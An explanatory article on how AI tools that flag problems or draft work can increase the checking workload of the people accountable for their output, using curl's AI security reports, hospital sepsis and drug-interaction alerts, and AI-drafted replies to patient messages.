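# When AI assistance increases the workload of the humans meant to oversee it

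## How AI assistance can add to the work of checking

On November 5, 2026, the maintainers of curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, received an automated email listing 45 security vulnerabilities that Anthropic's AI scanning service had reported in their code. Of these, Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counts five confirmed vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that were not bugs and one that described the problem backwards.

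The maintainers had asked for the scan, and it led them to real problems, but they needed days of hard work to reach a first verdict on every report. Hospitals, online platforms, software companies and courts have had the same difficulty with AI tools that flag problems, draft work or check other AI output. They adopt these tools to save reviewers' time, and the tools often do so at the step they take over, but the people responsible for the result can still end up with more checking than before. This matters for AI safety too, because many plans for keeping capable AI systems under control rely on people checking what those systems do.

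An *overseer* is the person who must check an AI system's output and is accountable for the decision. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes an engineer who reads AI results "line by line" because "I'm accountable for it". An *item* is one thing to check, such as an alert, a draft, a code change, a post or a court filing. The *verification burden* is all the human time that checking takes: reading, investigating false alarms, correcting errors, handling disputes and maintaining the tool.

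Some professions have their own names for parts of this work. Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, defines "oversight burden" in software as the effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what AI generates. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, uses "verification work" for the effort clinicians put into confirming, acknowledging or rejecting AI recommendations. Both papers are more useful for their definitions than for their evidence, because Gəruslu draws on eight sources, seven of which are blog posts or similar writing by practitioners, and Modi's is a perspective article.

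### Three kinds of assistance

Some tools flag items as needing human attention, for instance by warning that a patient may be about to deteriorate. Modi writes that a hospital clinician who receives such an alert often looks up the underlying data, acknowledges the alert and records whether they agree with it, even when the patient's condition was already clear. Correct flags therefore take time as well as false ones, though how much of that time is wasted depends mostly on the share of flags that are correct.

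Other tools produce work for a person to approve, such as a letter, a translated page or a piece of code. Someone who writes a document learns the material along the way, while someone who approves it has to learn the material by reading. The amount of checking depends a good deal on the size of the output. Gəruslu contrasts tools that complete a line of code, which a programmer can accept or discard at a glance, with chat tools that return a whole set of tests at once, which the programmer must inspect much more closely.

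Some tools help a person check by citing the source for each claim, stating how confident the system is, or listing possible faults in a draft. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, reports that reviewers using a plain tool had to look at 100% of the output because they had no basis for leaving anything out. Citations and stated confidence reduced that to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. When the tool also verified its own work, the figure fell to 44%, but that version was 2.3 times slower and was the only one to exceed the error limit.

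One product can belong to more than one kind. Anthropic's scanner flagged problems in curl and supplied patches for several of them. A few patches were almost exactly right. Stenberg writes that more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

### Adding up the burden

The verification burden is a sum of four terms:

**burden = (items that reach a person × time to check each) + time to correct errors + time on disputes and reports that decisions set off + time to run and correct the tool**

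The curl case includes an example of each. The email contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs, and nobody had analysed the ordinary bugs by November 18. Of the 45, 41 pointed to something that needed fixing, and eleven of those were still open on that date. When a vulnerability is confirmed, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), the team also works out when the flaw entered the code, writes a public advisory and corresponds with whoever reported it. Running the tool also took work. Stenberg wrote scripts and did "lots of manual fiddling" to turn the scanner's archive of files into separate issues, then released them over several days to soften the impact on the team.

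AI assistance can increase a checker's total work even when it reduces the time each item takes. In a hypothetical case, a publisher of product manuals employs one editor to approve every translated page, then gives its translators an AI tool. The pages arrive cleaner, and the editor needs a third less time for each, but the translators deliver so many more that the editor spends longer checking overall.

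| Per week | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that reach the editor | 100 | 180 |
| Minutes to check each page | 12 | 8 |
| Checking | 20 hours | 24 hours |
| Correcting errors, at 30 minutes each | 5 hours (10 errors) | 6 hours (12 errors) |
| Answering customer complaints, at an hour each | 4 hours (4 complaints) | 7 hours (7 complaints) |
| Keeping the tool's glossary in order | none | 3 hours |
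| **Total** | **29 hours** | **40 hours** |

The editor works faster, and a smaller share of pages contains an error, but the editor's week is eleven hours longer. With checking time down from 12 minutes per page to 8, the first term alone rises once the volume passes 150 pages. The publisher may be happy with this, since it gets 80% more pages, but it needs to know that the increase comes partly from the editor working longer hours.

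Formal models of AI-assisted work include some of the same terms. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) defines the expected cost of handing a task to an AI system as the cost of running the system, plus the cost of verifying its output, plus the cost of redoing the task multiplied by the chance that the output is wrong and the worker notices. The model covers one task at a time and has no term for disputes or for maintaining the tool.

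*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation that includes the time spent doing the work as well as checking it. OpenAI's test set consisted of professional tasks that took an expert 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster, but an expert then needed 109 minutes to review it. The calculation assumes that the expert redoes the whole task whenever the model's version fails to beat a human one, which happened 61% of the time. The resulting speedup was 1.12. For the older GPT-4o it was 0.87, so trying the model first took longer than doing the task without it. Newer models fail less often, but review time still limits the gain. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that with 109 minutes of review, the speedup would be only 3.6 even if GPT-5 never failed. The graders were seeing each task for the first time, and practice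 would presumably shorten their reviews.

Lijo also models how long a reviewer should keep looking for an error, given how serious it would be to miss one. In this model, each tenfold drop in the AI's error rate shortens the checking by the same amount, about 2.3 times the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Going from 10% errors to 1% therefore saves the reviewer as much time as going from 1% to 0.1%. This holds until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile, which happens only at a very low error rate if a missed error would be serious enough.

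### Total hours, hours per item, hours per real error

People who disagree about whether a tool saves time are often using different measures. *Total hours* determine whether the available staff can cope. Managers see *hours per item* when they compare one draft with another. *Hours per real error caught* come closest to measuring how much time it takes to get the protection that checking gives. In the publisher's case, the total rose from 29 hours to 40, the time per page fell from 17.4 minutes to 13.3, and the time per error caught rose from 2.9 hours to 3.3. All three figures are correct, so a salesperson could accurately cite the drop in time per page and leave out the two increases.

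Curl's recent history shows that the accuracy of security reports and the work of checking them can rise together. Stenberg, who founded the project, told an audience that about one security report in six used to describe a real flaw, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. Then people began to send in reports that chatbots had largely made up, and the figure dropped to one in 20 or 30. By April 2026 the invented reports had mostly stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the confirmed share at 15 to 16%, so the team was again reading six or seven reports for each real flaw. But the total kept climbing, and by late May more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg gives the time needed as "hours to days per issue" and adds that higher-quality reports take longer. These are a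 maintainer's estimates, not timed hours, but it is hard to doubt that the workload grew.

The third measure also depends on what counts as a real error. The November scan of curl produced only one confirmed vulnerability for every nine reports, but nine reports in ten were correct if ordinary bugs are counted too. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality, but thought they described problems as vulnerabilities far too often.

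A low burden can mean that people have skipped the checking. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six, leaving the two wrong figures for somebody else to find. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term *verification debt* for the checking still outstanding when people carry an unexamined AI contribution into later claims or decisions. The burden counts only hours that people have already spent, so it leaves out this debt until someone does the outstanding checking.

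### Work that moves from author to reviewer

Sometimes AI assistance shifts work to someone else without changing the total hours. If the publisher's translators together save eleven hours a week, the editor's eleven extra hours cancel the saving. Even then, the editor's hours are not interchangeable with the translators'. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that an expert may assess in minutes a claim that would take a novice days, and usually fewer people can approve work than can submit it.

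*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's open-source projects after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. It compared projects in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. The least active contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for review. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer code contributions of their own. The study measured activity rather than hours, so it doesn't show whether total workload rose, and the Copilot of 2021 was far weaker than today's. Reviewers are still under pressure, though. In the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

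Checking the results of an AI scan can cost far more than running it. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which a scan of a large business application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Assuming half an hour per finding, engineers would cost $128,000 just to sort through them. In open-source software, whoever runs such a scan usually pays only for the scan and leaves the sorting to strangers. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that curl has responded by asking people, since October 26, to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that anyone can help assess them. This gives the maintainers more help, but each report still takes as long to read.

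### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

Engineers met this problem long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined it in industrial processes such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

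Bainbridge argues that people are badly placed both to monitor an automated process and to take over from it. Experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Skill at running the process fades without use, yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Perhaps the most serious difficulty for AI is that the operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions. If the plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

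The central claim is that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Even without that effect, the remaining items take longer on average. Suppose a queue has 80 easy items that take two minutes each and 20 hard ones that take fifteen, for a total of 460 minutes. A tool that handles every easy item correctly cuts the total to 300 minutes, but the average time per item for reviewers rises from under five minutes to fifteen. If a manager sees 80% fewer items and cuts the reviewers' hours by 80%, they have 92 minutes to do 300 minutes of work.

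Bainbridge wrote about processes that can go wrong in seconds, whereas a person reviewing a draft can usually stop and think. The paper also relies on other people's studies and reports no new measurements. One of its recommendations still applies well to AI assistance. If a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

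### Scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* is a family of methods that use AI to help people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge well alone. A person who cannot tell whether a long proof or a large program is sound may still be able to judge a specific objection to it. The help might come from a *critic*, a model that points out possible faults in another model's output, or from a *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge decides. The aim is to use a small amount of human judgement to supervise a much larger amount of AI work.

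Such a method is limited by human time, which does not grow with computing power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this with a cost of automation that can keep falling and a fixed budget of human hours. In this model, people can verify more if they become more skilled or get feedback sooner, but the practice that builds skill uses hours from the same budget. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) distinguishes routine tasks, where software can check the result automatically, from work that a person has to review. Human effort on the routine tasks stays roughly constant however much the AI produces. When a person has to review the output, effort grows in proportion to it, even if better tools reduce the minutes spent on each unit. A critic may well reduce those minutes, but it also gives the judge a critique to read, which may be wrong.

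## False alarms in medical alerts

A critique that reports a flaw in sound work is a false alarm, and hospitals have dealt with false alarms from software for decades. Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are a good recent example. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals run a model over every patient's record and alert staff when the risk looks high.

### How a score becomes an alert

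The model gives each patient a risk score. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, a nurse or doctor gets an alert, looks at the patient or the record, and decides whether to act. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms.

The number of alerts depends on four things. There are *n* patients, and a share *p* of them, the prevalence, will develop the condition. The *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of those patients that the system flags. The *specificity*, *c*, is the share of the other patients that it correctly leaves unflagged. Then:

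**alerts = n[ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)]**

The first term in the brackets gives the real cases and the second gives the false alarms. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that turn out to be right:

**positive predictive value = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)]**

The share of alerts that are real, called the positive predictive value, doesn't depend on the number of patients. A larger hospital therefore gets more alerts but not a higher share of false ones. The *number needed to evaluate* is how many alerts a person must check, on average, to find one real case, and it equals one divided by the positive predictive value.

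If 35 of 1,000 patients (3.5%) develop sepsis, a model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.94 flags 21 of them and misses 14. It also flags 6% of the other 965 patients, or about 58 people. Staff therefore receive about 79 alerts, of which 27% are correct, and check just under four alerts for each case of sepsis they find.

If only 1% of the patients develop sepsis and nothing else changes, the model flags six of the ten real cases and about 59 of the 990 other patients. Only 9% of alerts are then right, and staff check about 11 alerts for each real case found. The number of alerts falls by less than a fifth, from 79 to 65, while the number of real cases found falls by more than two thirds. For half of the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be 97.8% in the first group and 99.4% in the second.

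The alert threshold matters as much as the model. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a model that estimates the chance of a patient deteriorating within twelve hours. Its developers first set the threshold at 0.72, but so few scores reached it that the system caught 4.3% of the periods leading up to a deterioration. At a threshold of 0.153, it caught 35.2%, and 27.9% of its alerts were correct. Catching 90% would mean roughly 12 alerts for each correct one.

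### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) cites an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it.

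*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 in live use at four US health systems. Of 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays), 7,401 (3.3%) met standard criteria for sepsis. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score that would flag 60% of its sepsis cases before onset. On a scale of 0 to 100, that score was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so one hospital cannot safely use another's threshold.

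| At 60% sensitivity per encounter | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts checked per real case, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Alerts checked per real case, next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
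| Alerts checked per real case, whole stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The first three rows count each encounter once. In 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters, the patient developed sepsis, so staff would check four to eight patients for each real case. Emory's figures are almost identical to those in the first worked example.

In the last three rows, every score above the threshold is a separate alert, and an alert is correct only if sepsis begins within the stated time. Counted this way, staff would face 24 to 69 alerts for each case that begins in the next four hours. Many of these alerts are for the same patient scoring high again 15 minutes later, so nurses would not examine patients that many times. Hospitals therefore often silence repeats, which reduces interruptions but does not make the system better at identifying who is ill. When Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppressed further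 alerts on a patient for eight hours, the total fell substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and threshold. At 60% sensitivity, version 1 had a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% per encounter. Version 2 roughly halved the number of patients to check for each real case, but at least 74% of the encounters it flagged were still false alarms. A hospital that replaces version 1 with version 2 can expect to check fewer patients to catch the same share of sepsis cases, while a hospital that had no sepsis model can expect more checking than before.

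That extra work may well be worthwhile. Between 7% and 12% of the sepsis patients in the study died in hospital, so checking eight people to treat one of them early seems like a good use of a nurse's time if each check is short. Alerts are also more useful if they arrive before staff suspect sepsis, and correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign of a clinician's suspicion, such as an order for antibiotics. The study did not measure how long the checks took or whether patients did better. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite more encouraging results from a different sepsis system that monitored 590,736 patients. After adjustment, the hospital death rate among patients with an alert was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. However, clinicians may confirm alerts faster for some kinds of patients than for others, so the comparison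 does not show how many lives the alerts saved.

The accuracy figures for version 2 may be somewhat too high. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to version 2, which suggests that this effect was small. The researchers also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis encounters, depending on the site, because the model has no reliable score for patients who meet the criteria within their first hour and before a blood count is available.

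### Counting patients or counting alerts

A hospital that reads only the per-patient results may get more alerts than it expects. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed the same data per patient and per prediction. They ran version 2 silently at three hospitals near Boston, so that no alert could influence what doctors ordered, and applied a threshold of 25 across 31,951 hospital stays.

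The per-patient analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The positive predictive value was 14.5%, or six false alarms for each correct alert. For each hour of a stay, the other analysis used the highest score of the previous two hours to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. The positive predictive value was 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct alert.

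The two analyses also gave very different results for how well the model ranked patients by risk. A common measure of this is the *area under the curve*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring would give 0.5. The per-patient analysis gave 0.86 and the hourly one 0.62. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method is biased because it uses the time sepsis began to choose which score to count. It leaves out an alert two days before onset, even though staff would have had to check it.

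When Tuttle and colleagues muted a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then mutes the alert that would have come at the right time. Silencing still cuts the volume of alerts, but this result suggests that a hospital can lose useful warnings while saving its staff time. The Boston hospitals used the standard model without local tuning, and Tuttle and colleagues expect tuning to improve the results.

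Their breakdown by age shows that a hospital using the formula cannot assume that a specificity measured on one group of patients holds for another. Only 13.7% of alerts on patients over 69 were right, against 22.9% for those under 34, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, which by itself would make alerts more reliable. Specificity was 67.8% in the older group and 99.2% in the younger, presumably because many older patients are ill in ways that resemble early sepsis.

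### Drug alerts and overrides

Doctors and pharmacists have a longer history with drug alerts, which appear when a prescription may conflict with a patient's other medicines, allergies or kidney function. Most of these systems check the prescription against fixed rules, such as a list of drug pairs that can be dangerous together, rather than using machine learning. As with a sepsis alert, the doctor or pharmacist has to decide whether a general warning applies to this patient.

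The meta-analysis by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. The rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Doctors can be right to override an alert, for example when a patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble or when they plan to monitor the patient closely. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that expert reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. For allergy alerts, they judged most overrides appropriate in every study, with a range of 63.4% to 100%. The range for drug interactions was 0% to 95%, which is too wide to be very useful. Two studies in intensive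 care found that 0% and 82% of interaction overrides were appropriate. Each study used its own criteria, which probably explain the gap at least as much as the doctors' behaviour does.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) counted 38,409 alerts in the system's "very severe" category at one large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of those they reviewed. Almost half of the alerts were for one combination, two kinds of drug that prevent blood clots. The false alarms arose partly because the system ignored patient details, such as heart-rhythm measurements, that would have ruled out many of them. The hospital's doctors seem to have been mostly right to override the alerts, but they still had to deal with the nearly 34,000 they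 overrode, and the pharmacists had to review overrides too.

*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions or deaths. Harmful interactions were somewhat less frequent with alerts, and the range of uncertainty includes a worthwhile benefit. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the alerts are useless, but better evidence that hospitals installed them without knowing how much patients would benefit from the time spent on them.

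### Two explanations of alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* occurs when people see so many alerts, or so many irrelevant ones, that they stop giving them proper attention. One explanation is overload, in which busy clinicians lack the time and concentration to separate the important alerts from the rest. The other is habituation, in which people respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it before. Hospitals should remove uninformative alerts if they think the cause is overload, but might keep them and change how they look if they think it is habituation.

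Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The records included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

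Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received per visit. The likelihood also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. An alert counted as a repeat if the clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats (the abstract swaps these two figures). The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance. Ancker and colleagues take these results as support for the view that clinicians were overloaded by complicated visits and uninformative alerts rather than by the amount of work.

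The paper found no sign of habituation, but only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time, too few to rule it out in general. Acceptance of one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, peaked early and then dropped, but that reminder naturally becomes less relevant as the season goes on. The paper also cites an earlier study of alerts about clinical trials, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

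The paper found that repeated alerts for the same patient matter a good deal, and its main practical recommendation is to reduce them. When a clinician had overridden the first drug alert of this kind, they overrode the later ones 99.9% of the time. A summary on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, reports that overrides were unrelated to "repeated exposure to the same alert". That is a fair account of the habituation test, but a reader could easily conclude that repeats for the same patient do not matter either.

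The study compared clinicians with one another and did not change anyone's alerts, so the repeats may not have caused the low acceptance. Low acceptance could also cause repeats, since a reminder about an overdue test may come back at the next visit if the clinician ignores it. An experiment that removed repeats for some clinicians and not others would show whether repeats lower acceptance.

Ancker and colleagues also mention a less worrying explanation for some of the overrides, *probability matching*, which is people's tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it proves worthwhile. A nurse who has learned that one alert in 25 is right, and who responds to few of them, may not be tired. However, the nurse could still miss the alert that is right.

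Interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia suggest that overload and habituation both occur (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*). Some found it tiring to work out what an alert meant and how to respond. Others had stopped reading alerts, and one compared the job to "whack-a-mole". Many said they could quickly recognise and dismiss familiar alerts without feeling fatigued, although an observer counting clicks would probably have classed them as fatigued. Newton and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue is a matter of degree and that researchers should ask clinicians about it as well as count their overrides.

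Researchers have not agreed on how to measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three of the reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a review that aimed to produce a common definition of alarm fatigue, a closely related term, similarly found that many publications offered no formal definition.

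Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This is clearly better than the override rate, which counts sensible and dangerous dismissals alike. However, someone has to judge which responses were appropriate, which adds more checking work. The measure could also miss a system that overwhelms people from its first day, because there would be no earlier period of better responses to compare with.

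### Alert budgets

Developers often choose a threshold based on the model's accuracy and find out afterwards how many alerts it produces. For intensive care, Martin-Loeches and Cai propose that the clinical team first agree on an *alert budget*, which sets the number of alerts it can handle and the share that must be worth acting on. The developers then train the model and set the threshold to catch as many real cases as possible within that budget.

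In Martin-Loeches and Cai's example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, making 120 scores. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. With a positive predictive value of 20%, roughly five of the six are false alarms. Suppose the unit will accept at most two alerts a day and requires at least one in three to be worth acting on, which means a positive predictive value of at least 33%. Then at most 1.7% of scores can trigger an alert. The numbers are only illustrative, and Martin-Loeches and Cai expect these limits to vary with staffing, the urgency of the condition and the harm done by a missed case.

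The budget also reduces the number of useful alerts. Six alerts a day, of which 20% are useful, include 1.2 useful ones, while two a day, of which 33% are useful, include about 0.7. Unless the model improves, the unit loses over 40% of its useful alerts to avoid four interruptions a day. This may still be the right choice, since alerts don't protect patients if nobody has time to read them, but the team should see both figures before it decides. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a less strict version of the budget, in which developers show the clinical team the number of alerts, the predictive value and the sensitivity at several thresholds, and the team picks a threshold it can manage.

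Tilquin, Le Liepvre and colleagues (2026), in *Short-term prediction of COPD exacerbations based on wearable vital sign monitoring*, set an alert budget for patients with chronic lung disease who wore a monitoring wristband at home. Earlier studies had suggested that clinicians would accept five to ten alerts per patient per year, so the researchers chose a threshold to produce about six. The system caught 74% of 42 flare-ups. Patients with this disease have one or two flare-ups a year on average, so even at a rate clinicians might tolerate, there would be roughly four to seven false alarms for each flare-up caught. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes the wristband, applied the method to past data, so no nurse has yet worked under this budget.

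An alert budget also needs revisiting when the patients change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, followed version 1 of Epic's sepsis model through the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the number of patients fell by 35%, but those who remained were sicker. With the same model and threshold, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

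## The time it takes to check an AI draft

A tool that produces drafts can slow people down even if many of its drafts are good. A doctor who rejects an AI-written reply to a patient has spent time reading it and still has to write one, whereas a nurse who dismisses a false alarm can go straight back to work.

### When a draft saves time

Suppose a doctor has read a patient's message and would need *w* seconds to write the answer unaided. If the software supplies a draft, the doctor first spends *v* seconds reading and checking it. A share *q* of drafts are usable, and a usable one takes *e* seconds to edit. The doctor deletes the others and writes from scratch. On average:

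**time with a draft = v + qe + (1 − q)w**

This is less than *w* only if:

**v < q(w − e)**

An AI draft saves time on average only if checking it takes less time than a usable draft saves in writing, multiplied by the chance that the draft is usable. If writing a reply takes 90 seconds, editing a usable draft takes 50 and half the drafts are usable, checking must take less than 0.5 × 40 = 20 seconds. A doctor who spends 30 seconds checking each draft averages 30 + 25 + 45 = 100 seconds per reply, counting checking, editing and writing, which is ten more than without the tool. Half the replies still take this doctor ten seconds less than they would without the tool, and the doctor may remember those better than the ones that take 30 seconds longer.

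If 80% of drafts are usable, the limit on checking time rises to 32 seconds. The limit is lower for people who are more skilled at the task. A doctor who could write the reply in 60 seconds saves only ten seconds with a usable draft, so if half the drafts are usable, checking has to take less than five seconds. The same condition applies to a judge who receives a draft ruling, though writing and checking both take far longer.

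Checking time varies from draft to draft. A reviewer can quickly reject a draft that answers the wrong question, but has to read carefully when a draft looks right. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. A doctor who skims to save time may miss such a draft and put the patient at risk.

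### Replies to patients

Many health systems let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and the number of messages rose steeply during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2023, Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, began offering hospitals a feature that drafts replies with GPT-4. The clinician sees the patient's message and the draft together, and clicks to start from either the draft or a blank page. The software logs each step, so researchers can measure the time before that click, which includes reading the draft, and the time from the click to sending the reply.

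Three hospital systems have published such measurements. The San Diego study is *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter et al., 2024). The Stanford study is *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma et al., 2024), and the study from Groningen in the Netherlands is *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum et al., 2025).

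| | San Diego | Stanford | Groningen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 122 | 162 | 100 |
| Comparison | With and without access to drafts | Before and after the tool arrived | Substantially used draft and blank page |
| Time before starting a reply | 21.8% longer | No significant change | 53 and 34 seconds |
| Time writing | No significant change | No significant change | 74 and 88 seconds |
| Total time | Not reported | No significant change | 153 and 157 seconds, no significant difference |

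The San Diego study has the strongest design. Tai-Seale and colleagues gave 25 randomly chosen volunteers access to AI drafts at once and another 27 access three weeks later, and also followed 70 doctors who had not volunteered. Reading time rose, while writing time fell by an estimated 5.9%, a change that could easily be chance. Based on the first group's starting medians of 26 seconds for reading and 70 for writing, that is about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing. The researchers had planned the study to detect a 20% reduction in time, so it could have missed a small saving.

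In one of their examples, a patient wrote about a sore elbow, and the AI drafted a 103-word reply that suggested considering an x-ray. The doctor kept only the first sentence and wrote a 59-word reply saying that an x-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first. The doctor had to spend time reading a draft longer than the final reply and then replacing its medical advice.

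Clinicians in Groningen answered 919 messages and started from the AI draft in 58% of their replies, but they often deleted nearly all of it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues counted a draft as substantially used if at least 10% of its wording matched the reply, and only 227 drafts, about a quarter, met this low threshold. With those drafts, clinicians took 19 seconds longer to start and 14 seconds less to write. If a quarter of drafts are usable and each saves 14 seconds of writing, checking must take less than four seconds per draft to save time overall, which is too short to read a typical 50-word draft properly. This calculation is rough because the figures are medians and the clinicians chose which drafts to use.

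Checking drafts in Groningen may have added even more time than measured. Clinicians who chose a blank page were also shown a draft, so their 34 seconds may include looking at it and deciding against it. Rejected drafts may also slow down writing. When clinicians started from a draft and discarded most of it, the median writing time was 100 seconds, compared with 88 from a blank page, although the messages with discarded drafts may have been harder to answer.

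However, replies that made substantial use of a draft had a median of 54 words, against 34 for those written from scratch. In San Diego, access to drafts made replies 17.9% longer. The tool saved clinicians more time than the totals suggest if they would have wanted to write the longer replies anyway, but the extra words may instead be padding from the draft that gives patients more to read. Neither study asked patients whether the extra words were padding.

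Use of the drafts also varied widely between departments in Groningen. Orthopaedic staff started from the draft every time and oncology staff only 21% of the time, even though the model had the same instructions for every department. A hospital could turn on drafts only in departments that find them useful, or write separate instructions for each specialty, as Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest.

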